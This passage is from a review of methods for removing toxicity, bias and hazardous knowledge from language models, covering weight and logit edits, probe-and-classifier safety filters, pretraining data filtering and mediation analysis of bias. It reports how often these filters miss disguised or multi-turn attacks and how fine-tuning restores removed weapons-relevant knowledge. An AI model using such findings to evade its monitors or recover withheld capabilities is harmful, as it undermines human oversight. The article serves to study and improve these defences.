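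EigenShift worked best on MPT-7B, where it removed about four-fifths of the toxicity with almost no change in perplexity. It did very little on GPT-2 XL. It raised perplexity by 58% on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, though Shaik and colleagues call the change minimal for LLaMA-2. The comparison with AURA may also overstate how well EigenShift does, because Suau and colleagues measured a perplexity of only 7.0 for AURA on Mistral-7B.

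The LLaMA-2 result required setting 1,024 of the output matrix's 4,096 directions to zero, and an edit that removes a quarter of them is hard to call targeted. With 410 directions set to zero, toxicity was still 9.2%. Weakening five directions by a tenth, which left perplexity unchanged, gave 9.3%. Nearly two points of the fall from 11.1% therefore appeared with almost no edit, and may come from chance or from a difference in how the baseline was measured.

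Results were generally better in larger models. In LLaMA-70B, toxicity fell from 11.2 to 5.5% while perplexity rose from 4.5 to 4.7. In Mixtral 8x7B, toxicity fell from 10.9 to 4.4% with perplexity almost unchanged. LLaMA-13B lost more fluency, with perplexity rising from 5.7 to 7.8. In the five smaller models, accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most three points. However, such scores also stayed steady when Goyal and colleagues made GPT-2 Small incoherent.

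A lower toxicity score can result from describing a crime less exactly. In one sample, the unaltered model continued a news-style opening with a report that a group of men had allegedly raped a 15-year-old girl. After EigenShift, the model wrote that the men were allegedly involved in her assault. Shaik and colleagues count this as a success because the text keeps its intent and loses the toxic term, although the original version insulted nobody.

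### Adjusting the logits

Developers can also leave the matrix alone and correct the scores it produces. Two well-known early methods, GeDi (2020) and DExperts (2021), do this with small helper models, which must be trained for the purpose and run alongside the main model. GeDi uses one to estimate how likely each candidate token is to make the text toxic. DExperts trains one helper on toxic text and another on non-toxic text, then shifts each token's logit by the difference between their scores.

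Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, avoids this by comparing a model with itself. The target is bias that comes from the prompt, where a passage of context pushes the model towards a stereotype. The simpler of two methods, called Static, runs the model once with the context and once without it, and subtracts a multiple of the difference:

new logits = logits with context − γ × (logits with context − logits without context)

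At γ = 1 this gives exactly the logits the model would produce without the context, and higher values push the model further from what the context favoured. To keep the text fluent, the model may choose only from the 20 tokens that scored highest before the correction.

The second method, Dynamic, is meant to correct only the tokens related to the bias. It searches from layer 15 upward for the layer where the predictions with and without the context differ most. It averages the hidden states of the context's tokens at that layer into one vector, then scales each token's correction by that token's cosine similarity to the vector. Dynamic therefore uses information from a hidden layer but changes only the logits.

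Xia tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28. These are the StereoSet results for Llama, by type of answer chosen:

| Setting | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context, no correction | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Static, γ = 1 | 31.7% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Static, γ = 1.5 | 20.1% | 63.3% | 15.1% |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
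| Context deleted | 18.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% |

Dynamic cut stereotypical answers by 62% in Llama and 69% in Qwen, and only about 0.6% of its outputs matched none of the three options. Stronger corrections led to more unrelated answers, a sign that the model was no longer choosing sensibly.

Both methods require someone to know which part of the prompt carries the bias. Anyone who knows that can delete it instead, which worked better than either correction, as the last row of the table shows. A correction would be useful where the context also contains facts that the answer needs, but Xia did not test this case separately. At γ = 1, the formula should reproduce the model's behaviour without the context, yet 31.7% of the answers were stereotypical instead of 18.5%, and Xia does not explain the gap.

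The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Dynamic lowered the stereotype rate from 68.1 to 51.7% on Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns, and from 72.4 to 55.6% on BBQ. These are relative reductions of 24 and 23%, although the paper's text gives 62 to 70% for all datasets.

Xia also reports that editing Llama's hidden states made 97% of its outputs invalid at steering strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10. The experiment used activation steering at layer 16 of 32, with a vector computed from 500 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical prompts. Xia concludes that such edits conflict with the safety training of aligned models, which are trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

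Poor tuning alone could explain the experiment's result. The experiment covers one layer and no strength below 1, and if strengths across a tenfold range all fail equally badly, the lowest may already have been far too high. If the edit failed because it conflicted with safety training, it should do less damage to the version of Llama without that training, but Xia reports no such comparison. The logit methods also had an advantage, because their outputs were restricted to likely tokens and re-ranked to yield one of the three options. Hidden-state edits do not make every aligned model collapse, since the chat version of Gemma-2-2B could still answer questions when Goyal and colleagues steered it.

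### Filters that read the whole exchange

An external filter can evaluate a full answer, including one that is harmful as a whole even though no single word is. The most detailed public figures on such filters come from systems meant to stop models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. These figures cover the resources filters use and how often they make mistakes in heavy use, but they don't measure how well filters handle toxicity or bias.

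Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one model to check prompts and another to check answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their successor, an exchange classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt, because the same answer can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another.

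Most of the compute savings come from checking in two stages. A linear probe monitors the hidden states of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). The probe can be oversensitive because its alarms only lead to a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

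| System | Computing cost of the safeguard | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The compute figures are relative to the first row. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier does. If the older system's overhead was close to the 23.7% that Anthropic reports, the new one adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

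The improvement in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system, its refusal rate was 0.073%, and two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates count all refusals, including correct ones, so mistaken refusals must be rarer still. The vulnerability rates in the last column are based on very few cases. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and a second would have doubled its rate, so there is too little data to rank the three newer systems.

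Training a probe to work during generation is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the opening of a harmful answer may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it was not penalized for giving an innocent opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not end a conversation.

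The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe's mistakes also differed from those of the external classifiers, which is why combining the two worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

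### Which layers a detector should read

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, and every version restricted to fewer layers did worse. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports a similar pattern on safety and sentiment benchmarks, where probes that combined information from all layers and tokens outperformed a method that reused only the logits.

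These results qualify the argument from completeness. The final hidden state contains everything that can affect the next token, but it may not preserve everything the model computed about the text. Some information from earlier layers is still useful to a filter that has to judge a whole conversation.

The final layers are still a good place to detect harmful content. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, fine-tuned only the final layer of a model as a detector, and this detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, measured how well a single direction separates toxic from harmless prompts at each layer. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC on ToxiGen, a large set of mostly implicit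 hate speech, was 0.68 at layer 3 and peaked at 0.83 at layer 13. It was still 0.81 at layer 28, so little of this signal was lost by the final layer.

Ermellino and colleagues then used 500 labelled prompts to train a linear probe at the best layer of each model. They compared the probes with published guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught. On ToxiGen, logistic-regression probes scored 0.70 to 0.75, while the best guard model scored 0.67. On financial prompts, the probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.99, while the best guard model scored 0.88.

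The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples from each test set and the guard models were not. The ToxiGen scores are also less impressive than they look, since about half of that dataset is toxic and a filter that flagged every prompt would score about 0.67. Ermellino and colleagues do not report false-refusal rates, which would show how many harmless prompts their probes block.

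They describe the direction as causally involved in the model's decisions, but their experiment does not test this. They subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and fed the results back to the same probe, which then classified nearly all of them as safe. Subtracting a probe's own direction is bound to lower its score, and they did not check whether the model's output changed.

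Google's probes for its Gemini models show how much a detector's design matters in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of one middle layer to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's prompt, so they filter inputs rather than outputs, but the same kind of detector could monitor answers.

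The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short request buried in a very long prompt hardly changes the average. It missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got the best results with probes that respond to the most suspicious part of a prompt. The one they selected computes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

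| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long coding requests | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
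| Deliberately disguised attacks | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash and matches or beats it on several rows. But a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean wrongly flagging 7,000 of every million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Neither detector works well against people trying to deceive it.

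### What a filter cannot judge

A filter that sees only text has to guess how the model will interpret a prompt, or what an answer will lead to. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this objection in a set of theorems. The first, on prompt filters, shows that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the harmless ones.

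The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but have not proved any of them secure. The theorem also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights during use. Ball and colleagues consider the difference in computing time realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter.

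Their theorem on output filters does not require such a difference. For every language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This proof also relies on time-lock puzzles. The standard of harm is a function that represents a text's consequences in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

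Both theorems state that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct are contrived. The results rule out a general guarantee that an external filter will work on every model, but they do not imply that filters often fail on ordinary ones. Ball and colleagues add that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

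How hard it is to filter outputs depends on the concept. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to determine whether a text is harmful. Open insults are fairly easy to identify, although toxicity filters make more mistakes on some dialects than on others. Bias can be much harder to detect. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. Every sentence in such a plan might pass a filter. Misinformation is harder still, because a false statement can look as plausible as a true one, and a filter cannot distinguish them without independent knowledge of the facts.

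Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. This is a reason not to rely on external filters alone, but it does not favour removal in early layers over other internal methods. Probes have this access, so the theorem on prompt filters does not cover them, though they are not guaranteed to succeed where external filters fail.

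## The case for keeping the concept out during training

Filters, steering and weight edits all act on a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. A third position holds that this is too late, whichever layer the method targets. On this view, a concept first forms when the model encounters the text that teaches it during training, and developers should act then or earlier. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the general case in *Position*. They want researchers to stop treating models as fixed objects and learn to predict a model's behaviour from early training signals, so that developers can intervene when training goes wrong.

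In 2020, after further training on clean text had reduced GPT-2's toxicity without eliminating it, Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining data, the huge collection of documents it learns from first. Later work on unlearning strengthened this concern by showing that removed knowledge often returns after a little more training. A model that never acquired the knowledge has nothing to recover, which matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. The drawback is that developers have to decide what to leave out before they pay for the training run.

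### Leaving out a subject

The largest experiment here concerns biology that might help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on such subjects. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The strict filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version had a classifier recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and it let almost half back in.

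O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. They did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains small add-on matrices in a finished model so that the hidden states for harmful text end up at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking was applied at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of 32, which covers early, middle and late layers. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

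This is good evidence that removing a concept after training can be too late, whichever layers the removal targets, but only for one family of methods. O'Brien and colleagues did not test edits to the lookup layers, which Guo and colleagues had found harder to undo than other edits.

Filtering also did not stop models from using answers in a passage they were given, while circuit breaking mostly did. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. Adding deliberately false biology papers to the training data did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

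O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get. The dataset they used in the attack came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker who wants to make a model toxic can find abusive text for free on the web.

### Leaving out single tokens

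Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data because filtering whole documents either discards harmless text or lets harmful passages through. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford picked out about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. Running the autoencoder over a whole training set would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it marked. With loss masking, the model still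 reads a medical token but is never trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Both kinds of token filtering worked better than dropping documents, because they did less harm to biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. With token removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure appears to be an extrapolation, because the trained models span only about a factor of 100 in compute. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so the effect was large by a more direct measure too.

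Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common unlearning method. RMU fine-tunes a trained model so that its hidden states for the unwanted subject move towards a random vector while those for other subjects change little. Rathi and Radford then retrained each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it matched a model trained on unfiltered data. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as much, and the document-filtering model only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

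### Training against the subject

Filtering alone doesn't control how the model behaves on the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the discarded documents to train the model away from that subject. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which changes the weights to make the next token in those documents less probable.

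They then measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For this comparison, they applied RMU on top of document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
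| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

DETER was more than twice as resistant to attack as filtering or RMU at every model size, and the largest DETER model needed 20 times as much text to recover as the largest model trained with filtering alone. A model's apparent ignorance before the attack was a poor guide to its resistance. The largest RMU model did worse on medical questions than the DETER model before the attack, yet it needed only a fourteenth as much text to recover.

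An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps a running record of past updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the model appeared to lose far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Using separate records avoided most of that damage and left the model at least as resistant to the attack.

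Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that a filtered model needed 85 to 92 million tokens to relearn biology, so figures from different studies cannot be compared directly. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, and a filtered model could probably close much of the gap on PubMed just by learning how journal articles are written. Their tests with medical questions are more informative. On these, the DETER model was still worse than the document-filtered model at the end of the attack, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

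### Giving the knowledge a removable place

All these methods depend on finding the unwanted text, and classifiers make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their own method, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines that knowledge to parameters that developers can delete afterwards.

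They tested it on biology, with a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treated the text in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters were set to zero, so that the model learned to work without them.
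- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

At the end, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The advantage is that once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unwanted text that the classifier misses mostly changes them and not the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

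The Wikipedia model trained with SGTM needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. The dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched SGTM's 92 million, but the model lost more knowledge of those subjects. SGTM needs about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Developers can also keep the full version for trusted users, so one training run yields two models.

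The argument for early removal assumes that a concept has a separate origin, and SGTM gives it one. But SGTM reserves heads and neurons in every layer, so it is not evidence for targeting early layers. It has also been tested only on small models, with prediction loss as the measure of knowledge.

### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

A classifier can recognise subjects such as biology and medicine. For social bias, the evidence comes from tracking how it appears during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 saved checkpoints of open models. Its most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs, where a score of 50% would mean no overall preference for stereotypes.

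| Point in training | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| After 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After mid-training and post-training | 59.7% |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected text, and post-training turns the model into an assistant. Neither changed the overall score much. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the rise came even earlier, and the score was 57.7% after about 1% of pretraining.

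Bias rose together with the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and Yahia and colleagues think both have the same cause. They counted how often the words in each test sentence occur near each other in the training data. From step 2,000 of 1.9 million onwards, the model tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred near each other more often in that data. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model that predicts text well will learn that association.

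The researchers also tested whether post-training had changed how bias works inside three families of models. They applied causal tracing to the words naming a group, restoring some hidden states from the same model and others from its counterpart before or after post-training. The counterpart's states restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own. The strength of individual biases changed, but not in a consistent direction. For example, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

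Yahia and colleagues conclude that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training", but their results support only part of this. They found that ordinary post-training, which was meant to produce a capable assistant, leaves these biases in place. They did not test any post-training method designed to reduce bias, or any debiasing method during pretraining.

It did test the effect of different training data, and the results are discouraging. Across 25 models trained on different mixtures and filtered versions of web text, no recipe reliably reduced bias. Removing Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Even these shifts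 may be mostly noise, since the scores spanned 3.9 points in a separate set of ten models that differed only in their random seed.

The timing is also inconclusive. If bias comes from word patterns throughout the data, a model corrected in the first 7% of pretraining would probably become biased again when it returned to the same data. Developers would have to keep correcting it or change the patterns in the data. A late intervention can at least lower the measured bias, as Xia's logit corrections did for stereotypes prompted by context.

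### When toxic training data helps

There is evidence that keeping toxicity out of the training data can backfire. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has learned more about toxicity is easier to detoxify.

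In a toy model, the directions for concepts that were rare in training overlapped the most with those for other concepts. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have no direction for toxicity that can be subtracted without affecting other concepts.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 24-layer model, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. They then steered each model away from toxicity at three strengths, using the 30 attention heads that detected it best. After steering, the models trained with about 10% 4chan data were the least toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and perplexity calculated from the losses reported in the paper.

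| Training data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |
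| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly less toxic than the clean model at almost the same perplexity. Stronger steering damaged the 4chan model's fluency more than the clean model's, so comparing them at equal strength requires more care. Medium steering of the 4chan model raised perplexity about as much as strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is more convincing, because preference training barely improved the clean model but cut the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 13.0.

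Without the later intervention, though, the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two. Its advantage depends on that intervention, which anyone with the weights can leave out. The experiment also used one small model and one unusually abusive website, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic data for themselves.

### Why results on knowledge may not carry over

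O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile their success with these findings. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, which comes from a small share of documents and which a model can't work out from general reading. In their view, it doesn't work for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular knowledge, since a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. In support, they tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. The explanation is still a guess, since no experiment has applied the same filter, model and attack to both kinds of target.

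A more specific reason is that filtering out a concept can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. A model that has never seen medical terms only has to detect that they are unfamiliar, so this result need not contradict the finding that a model must know a concept to handle it. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from their training. Toxic text offers no such cue, because most of its words also appear in harmless sentences.

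O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use harmful information when the prompt supplies it. This weakness is also likely to be worse for toxicity, because a user can write a line of abuse and ask for more, without first having to find the material as they would for a weapons protocol.

Bias is harder still to filter, if Yahia and colleagues are right about its cause. A sentence about a nurse who finished her shift is accurate and harmless, but the stereotype comes from millions of sentences like it. Misinformation falls somewhere in between. A false claim can be as specific as a fact in biology, but articles that debunk it use the same words as articles that spread it, so a filter that removes the subject would also remove the corrections.

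## Where toxicity, bias and falsehood form inside the model

The argument for early removal assumes that unwanted concepts can be traced to the model's early layers. Researchers have studied the origins of bias, harmful content and falsehood separately, and they sometimes disagree about where even the same concept originates in the same model.

"Early" here refers to a layer's position in the model, not to a stage of training. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes appear in the first few percent of pretraining, but a model can learn something early in training and still compute it in a late layer.

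### How causal mediation analysis works

Causal mediation analysis tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it. In the standard example from statistics, a drug gives patients headaches, and some patients take aspirin for them, which also affects their health. The drug therefore affects health both directly and through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) in place of the aspirin.

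Their worked example starts from the words "The nurse said that".

1. The model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14.
2. The researchers replace "nurse" with "man". "He" now gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
3. The total effect is the relative increase in the ratio: 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
4. They put "nurse" back, but set one neuron to the value it had when the model read "man". The relative increase in the ratio is now that neuron's indirect effect. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, for instance, the indirect effect would be 1.

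Step 4 also works for a group of neurons or for attention heads. Vig and colleagues averaged the results over 2,873 sentence openings, made by combining each of 17 templates with each of 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the model learns the association in training.

### Gender bias

In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, swapping 4% of the neurons changed the pronoun as much as swapping all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in layer 1 or in the word embeddings (often called layer 0), the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model.

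This is the best evidence that bias has an early origin, but the result is partly due to the experiment's design. Vig and colleagues swapped neurons only at the profession word. Swapping the whole embedding there turns "nurse" into "man", which reproduces the total effect exactly. In higher layers, the positions for "said" and "that" already contain information from "nurse", and a swap at "nurse" can no longer change that information. The effect at that position would therefore tend to shrink with depth, wherever the model links nurses with women.

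The comparison word, "man", causes another problem because it is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is female only by stereotype. A neuron that helps the model follow "man" with "he" would get a high score just for applying ordinary grammar.

Scores for single neurons can also be misleading. In GPT-2 Small, the separate indirect effects add up to 4.0, but swapping all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3, so most of the effect depends on neurons acting in combination. The pattern across layers also differs in five models outside the GPT-2 family. They lack the sharp drop after the embeddings, and in one of them, Transformer-XL, the effect grows throughout the first third of the stack. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for this difference.

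Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the same analysis to GPT-2 Small and to versions they had debiased or fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. The effects were again concentrated in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as one, and fine-tuning changed the neurons there most. They suggest that the harmful associations "may originally be situated in those layers". But they made the same swap at the same word, so the same objection applies, and the neurons with the largest effects also had the most room to change.

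The results for attention heads depend on the test. Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads accounted for the full effect of all 144, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12.

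Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched the same model and found heads linked to gender bias mostly in the last four of its 12 layers. They used three methods: mediation analysis, an automated search that removes every connection the behaviour doesn't need, and a learned mask that selects the most influential heads. Five heads were in the top ten of all three. But they used the simpler profession sentences and intervened at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. That token, "that", doesn't reveal a gender, so some head has to bring the information over from "nurse". They suspect that the late heads do this, in which case those heads would carry the bias but not create it.

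The location of the important heads can also change. Jeoung and Diesner used the same kind of sentence as Vig and colleagues, but found the top heads of ordinary GPT-2 Small in layer 0, the first layer. After further training on gender-balanced text, the top heads were in layers 1 and 5, and after fine-tuning for toxicity detection they were in layer 10. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) similarly found that bias-related computation in GPT-2 and Llama 2 was often concentrated in a few layers, but that the components responsible changed after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning was unrelated to bias. Developers would therefore have to locate bias again in each new version of a model.

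Reviews of work on other models mostly place bias in later layers. According to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found biased attention heads in the last third of models such as GPT-J and Llama. Bias neurons were mainly in the final layers, though in some models they were in both the first and last layers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) cites probing studies that detected social bias best in middle layers, even when the output was unbiased. Race may be harder to locate than gender. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a study that found racial information more scattered, across early and middle MLP layers.

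These findings can all be true if a stereotype starts as an association of the word, becomes easier to detect in the middle layers, and affects the pronoun through attention heads in late layers. But none of the studies traces a single stereotype through all three stages.

### The neurons that hold bias back

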